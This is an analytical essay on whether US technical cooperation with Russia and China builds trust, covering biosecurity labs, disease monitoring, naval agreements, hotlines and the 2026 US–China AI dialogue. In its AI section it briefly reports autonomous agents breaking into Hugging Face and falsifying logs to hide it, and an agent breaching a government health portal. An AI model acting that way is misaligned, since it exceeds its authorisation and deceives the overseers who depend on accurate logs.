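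No UN body or independent expert group has found evidence for the Russian claims. Some unease about the laboratories was still foreseeable, because a defence agency paid for them, they stored dangerous pathogens, and several were close to Russia's borders. American officials would surely question Russian military funding for laboratories in Mexico. A civilian funder and standing invitations to Russian experts might have reduced honest suspicion. They could not have satisfied a government that wanted the accusation for other purposes, and Russia's refusal to visit Tbilisi suggests that it had become such a government by 2018.

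The Russian charges, like the Cox Report on the Chinese laboratory exchange, treated past contact as evidence of a plot. They went further in one respect, because the programme had begun as help for the countries that inherited the Soviet weapons complex, including Russia. Twenty-five years of American assistance had given Moscow detailed knowledge of how the programme worked, and it used the programme's existence for propaganda.

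### The United States and China after SARS

The SARS epidemic of 2003 gave China a strong reason to want help. Officials had concealed the spread of the disease, first in Guangdong and then in Beijing, until a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the true number of cases in the capital. The government dismissed its health minister and built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its work with its Chinese counterpart. In 2005 the two health ministries began a joint programme on emerging infections, and American specialists helped China train field epidemiologists and enlarge its influenza monitoring network.

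This investment seemed to help in 2013, when people in eastern China began catching a new bird flu called H7N9. China reported the first cases to the WHO on March 31 and published the virus's genetic sequences at once. Within about two weeks, the CDC in Atlanta had a sample it could use to develop tests and a vaccine. China was far more open than it had been about SARS in 2003. American help was only one cause, since Chinese leaders had also learned from SARS that concealing an outbreak could hurt them.

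During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, American and Chinese teams worked in the same West African countries, and both governments then supported a new disease control agency for Africa. By early 2020, American officials were objecting to China's plan to build the agency's headquarters and warning that China might use the building to steal African genetic data.

Washington had meanwhile reduced its health presence in China. In March 2020 Reuters reported that the CDC's staff there had fallen from about 47 to 14 since January 2017. Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who had trained Chinese field investigators inside China's disease control agency, was one of those who left. She went home in July 2019, when she learned that her post would end. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan that December.

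### Would closer ties have brought an earlier warning?

Former American officials argued that someone in Quick's position would have heard about the outbreak sooner. This is believable because in the last week of December several Wuhan doctors knew that patients had a SARS-like virus, and laboratory results were passing between hospitals and private companies. The investigators Quick had trained might have called her. An informal warning could have reached Washington some days before December 31, when Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases.

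But the heads of the two countries' disease-control agencies already had close ties, and these achieved little. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, knew his Chinese counterpart, George Gao, and spoke to him in the first days of January. Redfield later said that Gao broke down in tears on one call. Gao had reportedly learned of the outbreak from messages circulating online on December 30, because local officials had not used the reporting system that China built after SARS. His government's failure to inform him limited what he could share. The United States offered to send a team, but China did not accept. Two Americans entered in mid-February as members of a WHO mission.

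Beijing also controlled information that its scientists already had. On January 3 the National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish findings on the virus without permission and to hand over or destroy their samples. Within days, several Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence. The sequence became public on January 11 because Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai let Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, post it online. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Officials did not acknowledge until January 20 that the virus was spreading between people.

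Zhang's decision, like Smorodintsev's 1958 remark about the paralysed child, shows that trust between scientists can get information past political controls. Both men took a personal risk to tell a foreign colleague something important. But a warning system can't depend on such acts, because governments can punish the people who take the risk.

An even earlier chance went unnoticed in the United States. On December 28, 2019, a Chinese researcher, Ren Lili, submitted a nearly complete sequence of the virus to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. The staff asked her for some missing technical details, but she did not reply, and they never published the submission. American officials disclosed this to Congress about four years later. If Ren had had a friend in Washington who knew what she had sent, that friend could have alerted the right people two weeks before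 the rest of the world saw a sequence.

Stronger ties might therefore have given the United States a week or two of informal warning. They probably would not have produced an honest official statement about how the virus spread, since Beijing withheld that from its own public. The extra time would have helped only if Washington had been ready to act on it, which is uncertain. Washington knew of a dangerous outbreak by early January and still had no working nationwide test for most of February.

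The pandemic then damaged what trust remained. In January 2020 Donald Trump praised Xi Jinping's transparency. By March a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army brought the disease to Wuhan, and Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". The WHO could not mediate as it had in 1959. CSIS describes WHO staff trying to get more case information from a reticent China without losing access to Beijing, which led critics to call the organization too conciliatory. The United States accused the WHO of being "China-centric" and temporarily halted its funding. China has still not released all the early data requested by the WHO's advisers on the origins of the virus.

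Two of the three supports that CSIS identifies in the smallpox campaign are now largely missing. Chinese experts have less freedom to speak to foreigners than they had in 2013, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026, so American and Chinese officials no longer meet there as fellow members. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for risky pathogen research in China. The two governments renewed their science and technology agreement for five years in December 2024, but narrowed it to basic research. Individual scientists still write papers together and exchange data, and an American official might well first hear of a new outbreak in China from one of them.

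## Does wider research find that technical cooperation spreads or survives crises?

American cooperation with Russia and China provides only a handful of cases, and in most of them a change in the wider relationship could explain the result. Researchers in other fields have studied parts of the same question using experiments or many more cases, but few of them studied armed rivals handling dangerous materials. Their findings can therefore make the claim that technical cooperation builds trust more or less plausible, but cannot settle it.

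### Disasters and diplomacy

Ilan Kelman, a disaster researcher at University College London, has spent more than twenty years collecting cases in which enemies faced an earthquake, flood or epidemic. The cases cover relief after disasters and work to prevent them, such as shared flood warnings. In *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* (E-International Relations), he concludes that this work does not start peace efforts but can speed up diplomacy already begun for other reasons. *Disaster Diplomacy Asia and Middle East* (Middle East Institute) reports no case in which disaster work created a new diplomatic initiative, in conflicts ranging from wars to frosty relations.

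The most common counterexample is Greece and Turkey, but their foreign ministers opened talks in June 1999, before the earthquakes that are credited with improving relations. That August, an earthquake killed more than 17,000 people in north-western Turkey, and Greece sent rescuers. Turkey sent rescuers to Athens after an earthquake there three weeks later. In December, Greece dropped its objection to Turkey's candidacy for the European Union. The rescues made the ministers' policy more popular, which is the kind of help that Kelman describes.

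Where no such talks existed, disaster relief did not lead to better relations. American military aircraft flew aid to Iran after the Bam earthquake of December 2003, but a few days later Iran declined a visit by a senior American delegation. American and Cuban weather forecasters have exchanged hurricane data through decades of embargo, and Cuba lets American storm-tracking aircraft use its airspace. This work is more like threat reduction than emergency relief is, because it is routine and both sides need it, but it has not ended the embargo.

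Kelman's method is weak because he and his colleagues judge case by case what caused what, without a comparison group of similar enemies who suffered no disaster. *Disaster Diplomacy*, an article in an Oxford research encyclopedia, reads the cases a little more favourably and accepts that disasters sometimes encourage diplomacy. New Security Beat reports that even reviews of many studies disagree about how disasters, conflict and peace are related. A defender of threat reduction could accept Kelman's conclusion, since speeding up a thaw is useful, but this would not help two governments whose relations are getting worse.

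### Do shared organisations prevent conflict?

Political scientists have tested a broader version of functionalism statistically. For each pair of states in each year, they count the international organisations to which both belong and check whether the pair had a militarised dispute, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other. Russett, Oneal and Davis (1998) did this for 1950 to 1985 in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* and found that shared membership contributed to peace, even after allowing for democracy, trade, alliances, relative power and shared borders.

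Later studies cast doubt on this result. States that already get on are more likely to join the same organisations, so peace may lead to shared membership rather than result from it. A simple count of memberships also gives a fisheries commission the same weight as a military alliance. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, addressed both problems and found an effect mainly among organisations with a security mandate and well-developed institutions. Functionalists would have expected technical bodies to have the stronger effect.

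Russett himself came to see organisations as less strongly linked to peace than democracy and trade are. Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, attributed the benefit to organisations made up largely of democracies, which are better at making believable commitments and settling disputes. If they are right, this benefit would do little for relations between the United States and either China or Russia. *Kantian Dynamics Revisited* (2016) lists studies in which shared membership reduced conflict, increased it or made no difference.

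*The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration* found that disputes between 1950 and 2000 were shorter when the two states shared more organisations. This effect came from organisations that help states keep promises they might later be tempted to break, while those that only help states learn about each other had no effect. The result is discouraging for scientific exchanges, which mostly provide information, but more encouraging for the destruction of weapons, which is hard to reverse. However, the length of a dispute is only a rough guide to trust, and a joint project between two laboratories involves much less than membership of an organisation.

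### Rivers and unofficial talks

Environmental peacebuilding rests on the hope that enemies who share a river or a forest will learn to cooperate by managing it together. The political scientist Tobias Ide compared environmental agreements between rival states and concluded in 2018 that they could support reconciliation, but only under favourable conditions, including stable domestic politics and a reconciliation already under way. He had too few cases to fully separate the effect of the agreements from that of improving relations.

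Technical cooperation between Israel and Jordan continued for more than a decade without spreading. From the late 1970s, their water officials met regularly beside the Yarmouk River to discuss how to divide its water, although the countries were formally at war. Their 1994 peace treaty included detailed rules on water, which the officials' experience probably made easier to write. But King Hussein could sign a treaty mainly because the Palestinians had reached their own agreement with Israel the year before.

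The Oslo agreement is the strongest example in favor of Track II, meaning unofficial talks between experts or former officials. In early 1993 two Israeli academics began meeting Palestinian officials in Norway, and by May the Israeli government had sent its own negotiators. Israel's deputy foreign minister sponsored the academics, who therefore had a link to their government, much as the Soviet physicist Velikhov had influence with Gorbachev.

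Dalia Dassa Kaye, in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), studied unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia. She distinguished three stages: participants change their own views, their ideas spread at home, and governments adopt them. She found much more success at the first stage than at the last. Her evidence came largely from people involved in the talks, who may overrate how much they and their colleagues changed. Her method could also understate the talks' effect on policy, because secrecy can hide it.

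Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage found firmer evidence of the first stage in Sri Lanka. They studied young Sinhalese and Tamils who had attended a four-day peace workshop together. A year later, the participants showed more empathy for the other group than similar people who had not attended, and gave more money to help its poor children. But these young people had no power over the war, which continued until the government defeated the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

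### From a colleague to a whole group

Psychologists have studied for decades whether meeting members of another group reduces prejudice against it. Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that it would if the groups had equal status in the situation, shared goals, cooperated, and had the support of authorities, law or custom. American and Russian weapons scientists met most of these conditions in 1994, although their equality of status was weak because one side was paying. Official support disappeared after 2014.

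Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. More contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the samples. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice. Allport's conditions strengthened the effect but were not essential.

Pettigrew and Tropp's most important finding for strategic trust is that the effect was almost as strong for the whole group (−0.21) as for the people actually met (−0.23). If that held for rival states, an American who worked with ten Russians would come to think better of Russians in general. But only 5% of the studies were true experiments. Most relied on surveys, in which tolerant people may have sought out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp answered that the effect was larger, at −0.28, where people had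 no choice about the contact. They also ran several tests for the influence of journals' preference for positive results, and in one of them the overall effect was no longer significant.

Later research concentrated on experiments and found a smaller effect. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by a sizeable 0.39 standard deviations, but the average was only 0.016 in the three studies that had published an analysis plan beforehand. None of the 27 tested racial or ethnic contact among adults over 25, and nearly everyone who runs a nuclear laboratory or a ministry is older than that.

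Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, gives the best current estimate of the effect of contact between groups. He searched public registries for experiments announced in advance, including unpublished ones, and obtained results for 41, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries. Contact improved attitudes and behaviour by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people giving a favourable yes-or-no answer from 50% to 54%. Where the same experiment measured both, the effect towards the group as a whole was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than the effect towards the people met. This contradicts Pettigrew and Tropp on whether the benefits of contact extend to the whole group, which is the question that matters most here, though only about a dozen experiments allowed the comparison.

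In two of the experiments, the goodwill was limited. In Iraq, a researcher placed Christian footballers in all-Christian teams or in teams with Muslims. Six months after the league ended, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or give to a mixed charity. In Norway, army recruits who shared rooms with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Hecker's account of his Russian colleagues follows the same pattern, since both sides still respected each other's work but disagreed completely about Ukraine.

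These experiments may still understate the effects of long scientific partnerships. The median amount of contact was one hour, whereas some laboratory scientists worked together for twenty years. Longer contact did not produce larger effects in Lowe's data, but none of his experiments lasted nearly that long. A factory experiment in India gives some reason for hope, because Hindus' views of Muslims improved when they shared tasks that needed constant coordination and mostly did not when they could work separately. Engineers who install a security system together also need to coordinate constantly.

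### From a group to its government

Strategic trust is a belief about a government, so contact would not necessarily build it even if it changed views of a whole people. The political scientist H. D. Forbes argued in 1997 that contact can end individual prejudice without ending conflict between groups. Many psychologists reject this distinction, arguing that a change of attitude towards a whole group is already a group-level effect. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for riots between neighbours, but less so for wars decided on by leaders who had no such contact.

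People also readily distinguish a nation from its government. Bick (2026) reports an American survey experiment in which participants read about a theft attributed either to "China" or to "the Chinese government". Among those who read about the government, 28% viewed Chinese immigrants favourably, compared with 14% of those who read about "China". They were also about twice as likely to say that people of Chinese descent in the United States were more loyal to the United States than to China. An American physicist could make the same distinction, admiring his Chinese colleagues without thinking any better of their government. The survey did not test this, and it asked about immigrants rather than foreign scientists.

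Governments' conduct may more often shape foreigners' views of their people than the reverse. Songying Fang, a researcher on the study described in Rice University's *Chinese prefer Europeans to Americans, but the feeling isn’t mutual*, suggests that Chinese opinion of Westerners largely follows news reports of what Western governments do. US trade and security policies get heavy coverage in China, which could explain why Chinese people think less well of Americans than of Europeans.

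Research on students who return to China offers some evidence that contact between countries can build support for cooperation. *Images of the World* compared people who had returned from studying in Japan or Canada with middle-class respondents to a 2006 national survey in China. The returnees were less nationalistic and more supportive of international cooperation, and they might influence foreign policy if they joined the elite. But people who choose to study abroad are probably less nationalistic before they leave, and they can favour cooperation in general without trusting the United States.

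### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best-documented example of technical cooperation that survived crises is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement, signed in Moscow on May 25, 1972, required both navies to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's exercises and refrain from mock attacks. Each navy could complain through the other's naval attaché, and delegations met every year to review incidents.

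*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the Americans nearly postponed an annual review meeting with the Soviets after the invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980, Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea, and the Americans counted six violations in eight days. The head of the US Navy considered a delay, but a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new agreement. The delegation went to Moscow in May as planned.

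The Americans showed their displeasure over Afghanistan by dropping the usual lavish outings. The Soviet officers were somewhat hurt and pointed out that their navy had not invaded the country. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 the Americans took them to a home and garden store in Virginia.

The reviews still resolved complaints. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman, a critic of the Soviet Union, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships obstructed the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that the Americans protested under the agreement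 and the interference ended.

The meetings also continued after the break over Crimea. The US Navy stopped regular contact with the Russian navy, but the two still held their annual review in June 2016, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports. Two months earlier, Russian jets had flown extremely close to an American destroyer in the Baltic, so the rules did not prevent every dangerous encounter. Space War's *US, Russia meet to discuss intercepts at air and sea* reports meetings in 2019 and May 2021, with the 2020 meeting cancelled because of the pandemic. It is unclear whether the navies have held a review since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

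Trust explains little of this record. The navies never agreed on how far apart their ships should stay. Moscow wanted fixed distances, but the Americans refused in 1972, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* finds that they were still refusing decades later. But the officers shared an interest in keeping their own crews alive, and they had a fixed date each year to raise complaints. The idea spread to other militaries. Moscow signed similar agreements with several NATO countries, and in 1989 it agreed with Washington on rules for other forces operating near each other, but the idea did not spread to matters on which either side would have found it harder to make concessions.

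### The space station

The International Space Station has survived worse relations between the United States and Russia, under far more public attention. The United States brought Russia into the project in 1993, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries, which was also an aim of Nunn–Lugar.

In April 2014, after the annexation of Crimea, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. It had little choice, because the space shuttle had retired in 2011 and American astronauts could reach orbit only on Russian Soyuz capsules, at a price that rose to more than $80 million a seat. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister in charge of space, mocked this dependence by suggesting that the Americans use a trampoline.

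The United States regained its own way to send astronauts into orbit in 2020, when SpaceX began flying them, but neither country could easily run the station alone. Russian engines and cargo ships did most of the boosting that kept it at the right height, while American solar panels supplied most of its power. In February 2022 Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, hinted that without Russia the station might fall on the United States or Europe. An American astronaut still came home in a Russian capsule in March. That July the two agencies agreed to keep exchanging seats on each other's spacecraft, so that each country's segment would always have someone aboard who could run it. Russia said the same month that it would leave after 2024, but later agreed to stay until 2028.

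Twenty years of living together on the International Space Station does not appear to have built strategic trust between the United States and Russia. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter. Cooperation also did not extend to the next big project in space. Russia declined to join the American-led lunar station and in March 2021 agreed to plan a Moon base with China.

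### Calls that nobody answered

The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked even though the two governments trusted each other very little. They set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and operators tested the teleprinter link every hour. During the Middle East war of 1967, Lyndon Johnson used it to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged American ship.

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 landed on the island without permission. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had dealt with senior Chinese officers when he commanded American forces in the Pacific. He and his colleagues called their Chinese contacts, but for hours nobody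 would answer. China held the crew for eleven days.

The American and Chinese defence ministries added their own phone line in 2008. On February 4, 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying the American action had not created a "proper atmosphere" for a call.

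This silence has at least two possible explanations. Chinese officers may have no authority to discuss a crisis until the leadership has agreed on a position, which seems to fit 2001 best. The 2023 refusal looks more like linkage, because Beijing cited American conduct as its reason. Six months earlier it had cancelled several military dialogues, including regular talks on safety at sea, to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Chinese officials also complain that safety arrangements make it easier for American forces to operate near China's coast, which would mean that a reliable hotline mostly benefits the United States.

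Prueher's calls went unanswered despite his personal acquaintance with Chinese officers, but some calls between the two militaries have gone through. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, a message China had a strong reason to hear. The military dialogues resumed after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, so restoring the technical contacts took a political decision by the two countries' leaders.

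Some Americans oppose stronger arrangements with China. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement would raise the standing of China's navy by treating it as an equal of the American and former Soviet fleets. It also says the original agreement gave the Soviet navy prestige at home and a relationship with the Americans that the Soviet army lacked. That may be part of why Soviet admirals preserved the agreement.

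### What do the survivors share?

Scholars often attribute technical cooperation's survival in crises to mutual dependence, equal duties, routine use and low publicity. Comparisons with other arrangements, including some that collapsed, help to show which of these factors matter.

| Arrangement | Equal duties? | Routine use? | Low publicity? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and the annexation of Crimea |
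| Space station | Largely | Yes | No | Continued after 2014 and 2022 |
| US–China talks on safety at sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | China cancelled them in 2022, and they resumed in 2024 |
| US–Soviet space agreement | Yes | No | No | The United States let it lapse in 1982 |
| European–Russian Mars rover | Largely | No | No | Europe ended it in 2022 |
| Indus Waters Treaty | Largely | Yes | No | Survived several wars, until India suspended it in 2025 |

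Cooperation doesn't need low publicity to survive a crisis, since the space station is world famous. Equal duties and routine use help, but the US–China talks on safety at sea had both and China still cancelled them. The US–Soviet space agreement led to a celebrated docking in orbit in 1975, and the two commanders became lifelong friends. But by 1982 nothing in orbit depended on the agreement, and the United States let it expire to punish Moscow over martial law in Poland.

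Mutual dependence better explains which cooperation survives crises, especially when a government that leaves to punish its rival would hurt itself about as much. A navy that abandoned the rules at sea would put its own sailors at risk, and either country would endanger its own crew by walking away from the space station. By contrast, Beijing believed that Washington wanted military talks more than China did, so it could cancel them in protest with little harm to itself. The same reasoning would also explain why Russia still notifies the United States of missile launches.

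Dependence on a partner does not fully explain which projects survive. The European Space Agency needed a Russian rocket and landing platform for its Mars rover, which was due to launch in 2022. It dropped Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine and accepted a delay of years. Unlike astronauts in orbit, the rover could wait safely on the ground. The cases discussed here are also well-known ones rather than a random sample, and agreements that lapsed quietly would be easy to miss.

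The Indus Waters Treaty is the hardest case for the explanation. It divided six rivers between India and Pakistan in 1960, and it survived the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999. India lies upstream and depended on the treaty much less than Pakistan did, so if the explanation is right, India should have suspended it much earlier to put pressure on Pakistan. India may have refrained because it had few reservoirs to hold the water back, so suspension would have achieved little. But it still had few in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty the next day.

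## What can US–China channels on AI risk expect?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and on an incident channel, through which either government can warn or question the other about a dangerous event. If mutual dependence is what keeps technical cooperation going in a crisis, both arrangements start from a weak position, because either government could drop them now without much harm to itself.

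### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, as Fudan University recounts. The first round, in Geneva in May 2024, was a disappointment. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls it a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks as another way to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, and the United States treated them as a specialised discussion of security risks. Chinese officials also complained at the meeting about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no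 joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi themselves achieved slightly more in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was worth putting in writing, but neither government is known to have planned to give up that control.

*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of a dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Events that summer made a dialogue more urgent. VOA reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Apparently no one in Washington had wanted an American AI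 system to break into a foreign government's computers.

The first exchange under Trump took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to establish the dialogue, hold another round in November, and set up the incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave nearly the same terms, except that the White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

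On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The new rules covered overseas data centres, where Chinese firms could rent time on advanced American chips they were not allowed to buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but Xi went ahead with the meeting. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always remains under human control.

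Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, telling CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

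No written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, according to VOA. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in its account, but no limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but there is no text for Chinese generals to follow or American diplomats to cite.

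### Is anything working yet?

The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the November round for the 27th, but it is unclear whether it took place.

There is also no good evidence that the incident channel is operating. In mid-November, officials had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not defined an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash.

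Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the September exchange, and preparations for the next round also went through the trade consultations. The dialogue therefore has senior sponsors who meet often for other reasons, but it is also easy to link to trade disputes. The two countries' trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. If it collapses, the officials responsible for AI safety will also be fighting over tariffs and rare earths. On December 1 China's commerce ministry was still accusing Washington of using the new computing rules to suppress Chinese AI, as 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白*. Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami on December 14 and 15, so both have a reason to continue the dialogue at least until then.

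Military talks are separate from the civilian ones. American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on November 2 and 3, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Neither side appears to have explained how a warning about an AI system would pass between this group and the civilian channel.

### What do people expect from the talks?

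Even supporters of talks are cautious. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Bessent's stated aim of preventing misunderstandings is modest (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that talks could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reports. But he thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

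Others want little more than a working line for warnings, and nothing they hope for requires either government to think better of the other. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worried that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not under attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each side explained how it sees the risks.

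Many Chinese commentators distrust Washington's motives for talks. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times, they were saying that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The November chip rules must have strengthened this view. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. A Tsinghua University research centre partly blames Beijing for China's weak position in the talks. China had not set out a clear public agenda, so the United States was shaping much of it.

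The corresponding American fear is that talks will give away an advantage. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will be reluctant to tell Chinese engineers anything that might help them catch up. Similar fears quickly ended an earlier exchange after the Cox Report.

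### Do AI experts have access to decisions?

Track II talks on AI began before the official ones. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese specialists to discuss AI and national security. Their work has produced a shared glossary, which is useful because the two governments use different names for the technology. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series that began in 2023, leading computer scientists have tried to agree on what the dangers are. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. That September in Venice, the group urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and proposed incident reporting, among other measures.

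These scientists nearly fit Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They share a concern for human safety, an account of how advanced AI could escape control, and a set of policies they want governments to adopt. They are weaker on shared tests of validity, because researchers have not agreed on how to show that an advanced model is safe. They also speak for only part of their field, so a politician who prefers to hear that the danger is exaggerated can easily find a distinguished researcher who thinks so.

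Participants in these channels have uneven access to leaders. Yao received a personal letter from Xi in June 2024, and Fu Ying, who helped lead the Tsinghua side of the talks with Brookings, is a former vice foreign minister. Such connections can matter a lot in a centralised state, but there is no sign that Yao advises on security policy as Velikhov did under Gorbachev. Many of the American specialists who know these talks best served under earlier presidents. In October 2026, two weeks after the governments had agreed on their dialogue, experts at Brookings were proposing practical steps for it from outside government, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

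The scientists proposed incident reporting two years before Trump and Xi agreed on a channel, so they may have supplied the idea, but the break-ins of 2026 better explain the timing. American policy on smallpox followed the same pattern. Such influence is valuable, but it concerns what AI might do. A Chinese leader could accept everything in the Venice proposals and still believe that the United States intends to hold China back.

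### Why is AI harder than plutonium?

AI safety work is harder than plutonium security to separate from the capability that the two countries are competing over. Improving the fence around a Russian plutonium store did not make Russian warheads any better, but a method that makes an AI agent follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a company. The results of safety tests also reveal how advanced a model is. A leak would do more harm, so cooperation would require more trust. With the earlier numbers from Kydd's model for guarding plutonium, reducing the payoff from being exploited from 1.8 to 1 would raise the minimum trust needed for cooperation from about 0.17 to 0.5.

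The state of the competition also affects whether governments are willing to talk. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions with China. McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks about cooperation. If both are right, American support for the dialogue could weaken just as Chinese systems become more capable and warnings from Beijing become more valuable.

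Governments have sometimes helped a rival become safer without giving away much. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly hoping that Moscow would adopt something similar. He explained what the locks were for without revealing how to build or defeat them. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, Washington refused. AI officials will often face the same choice between explaining a safety measure and handing over the technology.

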